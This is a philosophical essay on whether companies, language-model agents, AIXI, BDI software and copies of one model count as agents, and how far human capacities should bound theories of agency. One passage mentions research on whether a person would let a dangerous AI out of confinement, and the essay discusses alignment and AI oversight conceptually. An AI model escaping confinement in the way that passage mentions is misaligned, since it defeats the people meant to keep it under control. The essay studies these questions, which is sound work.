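Companies and committees have no brains, but people say that a company wants to expand or believes that prices will fall. Christian List and Philip Pettit take such talk seriously in *Group Agency* (2011). Their definition, quoted in Dai's *Beyond Personhood* (2024), says that an agent has representational states that depict how things are, motivational states that specify how it requires things to be, and a capacity to process both and intervene when the world does not match. Their simple example is a robot,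 but a company can fit the definition too. Its accounts depict its sales, its targets specify what sales should be, and its managers cut prices when sales fall short.

A group's view can differ from the view most of its members hold, which is a reason to doubt the sceptic's claim that only the managers act and that "the company" is shorthand for them. Suppose three directors agree that their company should buy a rival if and only if the price is fair and the regulator will approve.

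| Director | Is the price fair? | Will the regulator approve? | Should the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board takes a majority vote on every question, it contradicts itself, because it accepts both conditions for buying but votes not to buy. One remedy is to vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever those votes imply. The board then decides to buy, although two of the three directors think it should not. To predict what the company will do, a rival has to know its procedures as well as its directors' opinions.

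The example doesn't show, and doesn't need to show, that a company has a mind beyond its members' minds. If agency requires feelings, a company is not an agent, since nobody thinks companies feel anything. But the ceiling gives no reason to require feelings. A company can also do things no person can, such as keep to the terms of a two-hundred-year lease. The ceiling allows this because it limits only the abilities a theory can require of every agent.

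List and Pettit require more of an agent that people can hold responsible. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. A simple robot might be an agent by their definition without meeting any of these conditions. Much of the dispute over AI is hard to follow without this distinction between agency and responsibility.

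### Mental states or functions?

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that an artificial agent would have to be conscious to be a *moral* agent, one that is accountable for what it does. This is easiest to accept for blame, since there seems little point in blaming something that feels nothing. Other critics have denied that computers have a more basic kind of agency. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) review objections from critics including John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus. They find general agreement that purely computational systems cannot account for intentional agency, and that without such agency, it makes no sense to say these systems know what they are doing.

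The constraint allows a theory of agency to require consciousness or understanding, because humans have both, but that is no reason to require them. Himma's condition is supported by what accountability involves, and this does not support applying it to agency in general. Searle and Dreyfus need to show that acting intentionally requires a kind of understanding that no computation can supply, and they do offer arguments for this. If those arguments fail, they cannot rely instead on the observation that every intentional agent we know well is a living human being.

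Functional accounts define an agent by what it does. According to Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed three conditions in 2004: interactivity (the system and its environment affect each other), autonomy (it can function without direct external control) and adaptability (it learns from past interactions). None of these involves a goal. Wissuchek and Zschech add a fourth that does, normativity, which they take from Barandiaran and colleagues. They conclude that AI systems based on large models fulfil all four conditions more fully than earlier kinds of AI.

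The borrowed condition is weaker than the original. Wissuchek and Zschech require only that goals guide a system's behaviour, and users may set those goals. Barandiaran and colleagues do not accept a designer's performance criteria as a system's own norms. They also require an agent to help sustain itself, and writing a good report does not help a program do that. The two groups use the same word for requirements of very different strength, so a language model could satisfy one account and fail the other even if both groups agreed about the model.

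Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, drop the search for a single dividing line. They compare seven definitions from computer science and grade systems on four dimensions:

- Autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction or control.
- Efficacy, which concerns a system's causal influence on its environment.
- Goal complexity, which concerns how complicated the aims are that it can pursue.
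- Generality, which concerns the range of domains and tasks it can handle.

The scale for autonomy adapts one that engineers use for self-driving cars. Its lowest grade describes a system that can act only as its *principal*, the person or people directing it, dictates. A system's grades on all four dimensions make up its "agentic profile", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw up profiles for AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5 and a version of Claude 3.5 that could use tools. Profiles avoid some pointless arguments because they don't average different facts into one verdict. For example, a program that plays Go may choose every move by itself but be unable to do anything except play Go.

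Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly do not require agents to have mental states like those of humans. A robot might navigate a room and carry out complex tasks there without having humanlike beliefs about it. Leaving out this requirement suits their purpose, which is to help decide how much oversight a system needs. A regulator worried about a program that can empty bank accounts has good reason to ask how independently it acts, whatever mental states it has or lacks. But a high grade for independence would not be evidence that the program is responsible for any theft.

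### Do language-model agents qualify?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, which it can use over many steps to complete a task. Dai is sceptical of AI agency but sets out how such a system could satisfy List and Pettit's definition. The model's internal numbers carry information about the world and the current context. The user's request and the model's training specify what it should bring about. It intervenes by producing text or by moving a connected robot arm. Wissuchek and Zschech add that these systems can break a large goal into steps. For example, a system asked to manage a meeting can find a time, set the agenda, take notes and follow up afterwards without a separate instruction for each step.

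In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) use a definition from decision theory that they call *functional agency*. A system has functional agency if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They treat each ability as a matter of degree.

| System | What its actions depend on | What it represents about outcomes | How it adapts |
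|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The current temperature | Nothing | It doesn't |
| Self-driving car | An estimate of the state of the car and its surroundings | The effects of steering and braking | To driving conditions |
| Language model | The conversation so far | Correlations between prompts and responses | To the context |
| Human | Flexible knowledge and beliefs | What would have happened otherwise | By reflecting on how it learns |

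The definition requires only a minimum of each ability, not human-level ability, although humans rate highest in every column. Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt, not because it is unlike us. Their rating of language models applies to a model that answers prompts. A model that runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line also observes the effects of its own actions, so the rating of "correlations" may understate what the whole system can do.

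Critics can reply that an AI system's goals still come from outside it. Miehling and colleagues accept this, and say that functional agency is autonomy about means, not ends. Dai describes a stricter view, which he calls *volitional* and traces to Charles Taylor, that an agent makes decisions in accordance with its own internal desires. AI systems are not agents on this view. Dai proposes seeing them instead as the outcome of political processes, in which people with conflicting aims settle what a system will do.

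AI systems cannot be excluded merely because their goals come from outside them. Nobody chooses to feel hunger, and Millgram's battalion commander is plainly an agent even though his superiors set his objectives. But the commander can question an order, or refuse it because he cares about something else. If a language model declines a request, on the volitional view we have to find out whether anything in it plays the part that caring plays in him, or whether it has only learned to produce refusals, a distinction that a functional account can ignore. The model's own statements about what it wants are poor evidence, because it learned to write from people who have desires.

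O'Brien raises a different doubt with an imaginary computer. When the computer is in a certain informational state, there is an 80% chance that it will suppress a desire-like state its designer gave it, and a 20% chance that the desire-like state will guide its behaviour. Neither the designer nor the immediate environment fully determines the result, yet it isn't clear that the computer itself controls anything, and it may be only a place where causes operate. This worry is fair, but it resembles Velleman's complaint that the standard theory of action leaves out the human agent. A defender of that theory may say, correctly, that a person's psychology is richer than the computer's, but she cannot dismiss the computer merely because events inside it cause its behaviour.

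It is also unclear whether the agent would be the trained model, a single run of it, or the run together with its tools and instructions. The same model can hold thousands of conversations at once, with a different task in each, and people can copy the model or delete a single conversation. People draw these boundaries for their own convenience, which Barandiaran and colleagues' individuality condition rules out. Miehling and colleagues add that several simple agents interacting with people and tools may together have a kind of agency that none of them has separately. Such a collection would be an agent in much the same way as a company.

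There therefore seems to be a good case that language-model agents have functional agency, at least those that pursue long tasks and correct their own mistakes. The case that they have desires of their own, or are accountable for what they do, is much weaker. Dai doubts that they have the control List and Pettit require for responsibility, because a system may be unable to take an action even when it represents that action as morally better. This problem should shrink as developers give models more tools, but more control would not give them desires or consciousness.

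### A being with only non-human capacities

In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, an ocean covers a planet and seems to steady its orbit. The ocean has no limbs or speech, and no human could do what it does. Suppose something like it existed and had no capacity in common with us.

By the argument from clear cases, humans have every capacity that agency requires. Every other agent must have those capacities too, so if agency requires any capacity at all, a being that shares none with humans cannot be an agent. One can avoid this conclusion only by holding that there are several independent ways of being an agent, with no capacity common to all of them. Some philosophers have similarly said that games have no single feature in common.

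The constraint is less restrictive than it sounds, because any capacity can be described narrowly or broadly. Only the ocean can shift a planet, but if it does so to keep conditions as it needs them, it does what a person does by lighting a fire and what a paramecium does by swimming to warmer water. Bats find their way by echoes, which most people cannot do, but people also use information about obstacles to avoid them. A being that had nothing in common with us under any description would have to be stranger than the ocean or the bat, and it is hard to see why anyone would call it an agent.

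Under both the known-capacity and possible-capacity versions, a theory may not require every agent to be able to steady a planet, but it may count doing so for a purpose as *enough* for agency. The known-capacity version requires evidence about humans, not about the ocean, so any doubt about whether the ocean has purposes must have another basis. The version that covers only theories of human agency does not apply to the ocean.

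The norms-only version gives a stranger result, since it limits standards for acting well to what humans could do. Suppose a program that can compare ten thousand statements in a second writes a report in which page 3 contradicts page 400. We might excuse a tired human author for this, but it would be odd to excuse the program for the same reason. Yet the rule as worded forbids a standard that only the program could meet. The rule is also too permissive about dogs, since it allows standards that dogs cannot follow as long as people can. The argument for the norms-only version is that guidance should be something the agent receiving it can follow, so the limit should be what *that* agent could do.

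## How does the constraint bear on formal models of artificial agents?

Most mathematical models of artificial agents do not describe people, and some describe agents that could not exist. The computer scientists who devised them had to decide how much an agent can know and how fast it can think, but they rarely based those decisions on what humans can do. Their models therefore help show whether a theory of agency needs to be limited by human capacities or by something else.

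### An agent that no machine could be

Some computer scientists have wanted a definition of intelligence that does not use humans as the standard. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter (2012) treats intelligence as the ability to perform well in a large range of environments. He describes AIXI, the agent that would be most intelligent by this definition.

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles, numbered from 1 to *m*. In cycle *k* it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. If AIXI were playing chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. It chooses each action by this formula:

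aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program *q* that would turn the actions a₁ to aₘ into exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Each program *q* is a hypothesis about how the world works. It takes AIXI's actions as input and produces observations and rewards.
2. A program that is ℓ(*q*) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so each extra bit halves its weight. Programs that conflict with what AIXI has already observed drop out.
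3. For each possible future, AIXI adds up the rewards and multiplies the total by the combined weight of the programs that predict that future.
4. The alternating "max" and "Σ" work like a chess player's search through moves and replies. AIXI assumes that it will take the best action at each later step and averages over what the world might do in response.
5. AIXI takes the action that comes out best, observes the result, and repeats the calculation.

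Suppose AIXI has pressed a green button four times and received a reward each time. A 20-bit program that always rewards the green button fits this history, and so does a 26-bit program that rewards it four times and then stops. AIXI gives the shorter program 2⁶ = 64 times as much weight, which favours pressing the button again.

No computer can carry out this calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without producing their next output. Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all the programs that never finish, so no machine can work out exactly which ones belong in the sum.

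Hutter thought in 2012 that AIXI was at least *limit-computable*, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually get as close as anyone likes to the right one, although nobody could tell when it had done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI as usually defined is not limit-computable. One reason is that it is hard to determine whether two actions have exactly the same expected reward. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem, and it is limit-computable if the way the formula handles an endless future is also changed.

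Leike and Hutter also hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce approximations that converge to it, because otherwise it would be useless for guiding practical research. This closely resembles Flanagan's principle, with computers replacing "creatures like us", but it is much less strict, since the approximation may take longer than the universe has existed.

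Even a cut-down AIXI would need far too much computation to run. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), Hutter described a version that does better than any other agent limited to time *t* and space *l*. Its computing time is of the order of *t* · 2ˡ. If *l* is 100 bits, about enough to store twelve letters of text, 2ˡ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Cruder approximations have been more useful. Hutter reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules in advance.

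The argument from clear cases does not count against AIXI. Hutter treats intelligence as a matter of degree and places AIXI at the top of the scale, so his account allows for less intelligent agents. The norms-only version of the constraint would reject AIXI as a standard because *humans* cannot meet it, which seems irrelevant when no machine can meet it either. Someone who accepts unreachable ideals, as Carr does, has no reason to object to AIXI on this ground. An engineer might still want a standard that a real machine could meet.

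### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed such a standard. They complained that AI research rested on an ideal of perfect rationality that imposes "fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements". A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time under tournament rules. A writer for Edge makes the same point with the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision is not much use if it takes more than a few seconds.

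Russell and Subramanian's alternative is *bounded optimality*. Let *M* be a machine and *E* the set of environments it will face. Let V(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the average score that a program *l* achieves when *M* runs it in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = arg max V(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* that *M* can run.

A perfectly rational agent has the best of all possible rules for turning what it perceives into what it does, including rules that no program could carry out in time. Bounded optimality limits the choice to programs that the machine can run. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory playing chess against grandmasters. Its memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them do not play chess, but at least one must have the best results under tournament conditions,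 and that program is bounded-optimal for that computer.

Russell and Subramanian's approach also avoids the regress that troubled Simon, in which a person has to think about how long to think. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested that a rational agent should maximize expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberating, which can lead to the same regress. In Russell and Subramanian's approach, the designer works out how the program should deliberate, so the machine doesn't have to do so at each decision.

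A simple example shows how the best program depends on the machine. Suppose an agent must choose one option from a large supply, and each option's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the agent checks *n* options and takes the best one, it gets n/(n + 1) on average. If each check subtracts *c* from the result, the average net result is n/(n + 1) − cn. The *n*th check adds 1/(n(n + 1)) to the average value, so it is worthwhile if this is more than *c*.

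| Options checked | Average value of the best | Net result if a check costs 0.01 | Net result if a check costs 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.900 | **0.81** | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.00 | **0.98** |
| 999 | 0.999 | −8.99 | 0.90 |

If each check subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff, the agent should stop at nine, because the ninth check adds 1/90, slightly more than it subtracts, and the tenth adds only 1/110. If each check subtracts 0.0001, the agent should stop at 99. The slower agent would lose everything it gained if it made 99 checks, and the faster one would lose about 0.08 if it stopped at nine. If checks subtracted nothing, there would be no best number, because one more check would always help.

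If the slower agent is a person, nine checks is the right number only because of how long each check takes that person. A faster machine that stopped at nine would be making a mistake, even though the constraint might suggest nine for every agent. The relevant limits are therefore those of the agent being modelled. Simon's original wording allowed for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes him as calling for a kind of rational behaviour that fits the capacities "actually possessed by organisms, including man", so he treated humans as one case among several.

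The table assumes that the agent must fix the number of checks in advance. A machine that can decide after each check whether to stop can run a better program, which takes the first option worth at least 1 − √(2c). With c = 0.01, the threshold and the average net result are both about 0.86. This is the flat-hunter's problem on a different scale, and her rule of taking the first flat that scores at least 86 is bounded-optimal. Satisficing is therefore sometimes the best an agent can do, and not merely an easier substitute for it.

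Limits can also change what is rational in ways that nobody would discover by scaling down an unlimited agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Russell and Subramanian call it "a troubling fact" that unlimited players who know how many rounds they will play always defect in equilibrium. Abraham Neyman proved that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are machines simple enough that their number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

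One difficulty with bounded optimality is that a designer may be unable to find the best program for a machine, even though the machine could run it. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer. If a standard has to guide someone, this one guides the designer, whose limits differ from the machine's. The designer could also buy a faster machine, so the definition requires her to state which limits she holds fixed but does not settle which ones she should.

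Bounded optimality also cannot be used to define what an agent is, because even a thermostat that can run only one program runs the best program it can. Russell and Subramanian use a very undemanding definition, which counts any physical entity as an agent if we wish to view it in terms of its perceptions and actions. Their theory is about acting well, so it supports only a revised norms-only rule, which would limit norms to what the machine can run instead of what humans could do.

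### Plans in software

Human psychology has influenced another tradition in AI much more directly. According to Swarup's *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025), Bratman's planning theory is the most commonly accepted theory of agency among researchers on multi-agent systems. In the 1990s, Anand Rao and colleagues turned it into a software design known as the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent. A BDI agent stores beliefs about the current state of the world, desires for how the world should be, and intentions, which are partial plans for reaching a goal chosen from among the desires.

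For example, a hospital delivery robot could have the beliefs that Ward 4 needs blood by noon and that the lift is running, and the desires to deliver the blood and to recharge its battery. It selects the delivery as its goal and adopts a plan to collect the blood, take the lift and hand the blood to a nurse. The plan does not yet specify which corridor to use. If the lift breaks down, the robot updates its belief about the lift and plans to take the ramp instead, but keeps the goal and the rest of the plan.

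Bratman's case for partial and stable plans applies to the robot only if the robot, like a person, has little time to think. A processor that could compare every route through the hospital in a thousandth of a second would gain almost nothing from such plans. The planning theory is a good model for software to the extent that the software shares the limits that made the theory a good model for people.

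Words such as "belief" and "desire" may suggest that the resemblance goes further. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that enthusiasts for "agentic AI" neglect decades of research on designs like this one. He defends describing programs as having beliefs and desires by citing Dennett, who judges such descriptions by whether they help to predict behaviour. Calling a list of target states "desires" is harmless on that view, but the label is not evidence that the robot wants anything.

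Swarup thinks the BDI model leaves out too much. He imagines an adversary who tries to reduce an agent's agency by blocking its actions, interfering with its planning, shaping its desires or feeding it false information. A simple BDI agent might keep making new plans while the adversary defeated each one. He concludes that agents need to monitor themselves, and that an agent which cannot detect such attacks "effectively doesn't have agency".

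The argument from clear cases shows that this conclusion is too strong. Suppose a woman applies for forty jobs, and a former employer secretly persuades each company to reject her. She has no way of finding out and keeps rewriting her applications. She has less control over her life than she thinks, but she is clearly an agent. Self-monitoring may make an agent more effective and harder to manipulate, which gives Swarup good reasons to add it to the model. The example also shows that the constraint can be useful in AI when a theorist proposes a necessary condition for agency in general.

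When software is meant to imitate people, human limits belong in the model. Hu, Tong and Xu (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Psychological Simulation System for Human Behavior Modeling*, describe simulated pupils for trainee teachers to practise on. Each pupil is a collection of smaller programs that represent factors such as fear of failure, confidence and fluency with routine sums. These programs debate for two or three rounds, and the result determines what the pupil does. One pupil gives up when the teacher asks her to solve 2x + 5 = 13, but easily finds the area of a triangle. Removing her panic would make the simulation less realistic, even though it would improve her algebra. This is an application of the human-agency-only version of the constraint, which gives no reason to build such fears into a delivery robot.

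### Agents inside their worlds

Besides having unlimited computing power, AIXI is outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and learns about it only through the screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy is *embedded*, meaning she is part of the world she is trying to change.

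Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents like Emmy:

- They have no clearly defined channels for input and output.
- They are smaller than their environment, so they cannot hold a complete model of it.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They consist of the same kinds of parts as everything around them.

AIXI is like Alexei, the video game player in "Embedded Agency", in that it is outside the world it acts on. It can consider every computable world, but it is not itself computable, so no world it considers contains AIXI. A theory based on AIXI therefore explains little about an agent whose own processor might overheat, or which might meet a copy of itself.

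Even a trivial choice can become difficult for an embedded agent. Suppose a $5 note and a $10 note are on a table, and the agent wants as much money as possible. If it can predict that it will take one, it has trouble working out what would happen if it took the other. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(B and A)/P(A), which becomes 0/0 when the agent is certain that it won't do A.

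Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that tries to avoid this by using logic. It searches for a proof of a statement saying how much it gets from each note. If it finds a proof that $5 gets it more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

*If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.*

If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5. The claim that it takes the $10 would then be false, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. Martin Löb showed in a 1955 paper that when a system can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, it can prove the claim itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

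Researchers have made several attempts to model AIXI as part of its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine one version, joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else. They consider a simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and then receives the same digit as its reward. A person would notice the pattern after a few rounds, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on it. An adversary would have to choose these sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. A small mathematical correction also lets it learn any deterministic environment. Still, the result is a warning that an agent with far more than human powers may lack a power that humans have.

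Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI based on "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that can themselves consult the device. The oracles remove one unrealistic assumption by allowing AIXI's hypotheses to include worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter concede that the model still has unlimited computing power, which is also unrealistic.

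None of the four features on Demski and Garrabrant's list is specific to humans. An octopus and a laptop are also smaller than their environments and made of the same stuff. No human could meet a theory's requirement that an agent be larger than its world, but the more informative objection is that nothing in a world could. For models of artificial agents, it seems better to limit theories to what something within a world could have than to what humans have.

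### Are humans good evidence about AI?

People choosing between $5 and $10 take the $10, even though they are part of the world they act in. In asking how real agents manage this, Demski and Garrabrant treat humans as evidence of what an embedded agent can do. Researchers disagree about how much else can be inferred from humans, especially about the motives an advanced AI would have. This matters to *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems behave as people want.

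Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, in a post on the forum LessWrong, argue that humans are the one known case of general intelligence and should guide theories of AI motivation. One of them recalls that he used to see humans as "complicated hacks" with little to teach about alignment. According to the post, researchers who do consider people mostly ask how reliable they are, for instance whether someone would let a dangerous AI out of confinement. Turner and Pope would rather ask how people come to care about things. Such questions are attractive partly because they are sure to have answers. Some people have a lasting concern for their friends, so brains must have some way of acquiring it, whereas nobody knows whether a proposed method for giving an AI a lasting concern for others would succeed.

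Others reply that human beings are a tiny sample of the minds that could exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued that minds could vary enormously and that people go wrong by expecting an AI to resemble them. Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues against him at length. According to one reader's summary of the dispute, Yudkowsky also thinks evolution left humans better at some tasks than others, and worries that an AI's intelligence will be more general. If he is right, human intelligence, the known case of general intelligence, may be unusual.

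Humans are also a smaller sample than their number suggests, because one evolutionary history produced all their brains. For some purposes, the more than eight billion people alive count as a single example. Similarly, a biologist who had studied eight billion swans from one lake, and no other birds, would know very little about what birds can look like.

A single case is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. If someone says that no system that learns from rewards can care about anything except reward, a person who dies to save a stranger is at least an apparent counterexample, though anyone using this example would have to show that the brain's learning is similar enough to count. But a single case gives only weak support to a prediction that *most* intelligent systems will have some feature. Turner and Pope's argument is therefore strong when they use humans to show what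 is possible, and weaker if they expect an AI's motives to develop as ours do.

The number of possible minds doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't by itself prevent us from predicting which minds current training methods are likely to produce. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, which may give them some humanlike concepts. They may still not acquire human motives, just as an actor can learn to portray a murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

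Artificial agents also differ from humans in known ways. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point to the pace, scale and opacity with which AI systems act. They add that these systems solve expert-level problems but fail in unintuitive ways, and that social norms and institutions do not constrain them. Much of what keeps people trustworthy may lie in those institutions rather than in their brains, in which case studying the brain alone would miss it.

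Participants in a discussion of *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* are similarly divided. One says that researchers who rely on human supervisors should investigate why we trust some people, instead of treating this as a black box. Another answers that there is a massive gap between what children and other animals do and the difficult part of human alignment. Both could be right, since trust between people is worth explaining, but the explanation may depend on conditions that an AI does not share.

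### Nine copies at once

Each person has only one body and one stream of thought, a condition that AI systems clearly do not share. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents running its model Claude worked in parallel on a research problem in AI safety. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings through a common forum. In a total of 800 hours, and for about $18,000, they recovered 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

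The company that sells the model made this comparison, and the amounts of work were unequal. If the two researchers each put in 40 hours, they recovered about 0.29 percentage points per hour, against 0.12 for the agents. Later gains are often harder than early ones, so this doesn't show that the people were more efficient. But the agents' advantage may have come largely from the number of hours they could work in parallel.

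A team of twenty people could also work 800 hours in a week, but no human team can consist of copies of one member, with the same training and habits of thought. As with Lem's ocean, the constraint lets a theory count such a system as one agent, or as nine, provided that the theory does not require every agent to have the same ability.

But the demonstration raises questions that a theory modelled on people would probably overlook. Suppose nine copies must each choose one of nine equally promising hypotheses to test before knowing what the others have chosen. If they all reason identically, they will all test the same one, and eight of them will waste their time. If each picks at random, they will test about six different ones on average. A researcher working alone can reasonably choose whichever hypothesis looks best without worrying about ties, but this is a bad rule for copies because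 it can lead them all to the same choice.

Copies also make an old puzzle about the prisoner's dilemma more practical. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If a player assigns probability *p* to the other choosing as it does, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperation looks better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. For an exact copy in the same situation, *p* would be close to 1.

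Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a successor to AIXI that predicts its own actions along with everything else, so it treats its own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. They give AI systems that share one base model as an example of similar agents. Defenders of causal decision theory reject this reasoning because a player's choice in a prisoner's dilemma has no effect on its copy's choice, and defecting gives a better result whatever the copy does. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly with imaginary twins. Human limits do not help to decide it, because a person could follow either rule but has hardly ever had an exact copy to play against.

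Copies of a model raise a different problem for Bratman's planning theory, which requires an agent's intentions to be consistent with one another. If one copy intends to delete a file and another intends to revise it, either a single agent has inconsistent plans or two agents have failed to coordinate. With people, we can usually tell which it is by whether the intentions belong to one body or two, so a theory of human planning can take the answer for granted. A theory that covers copies has to explain what makes several intentions belong to one agent.
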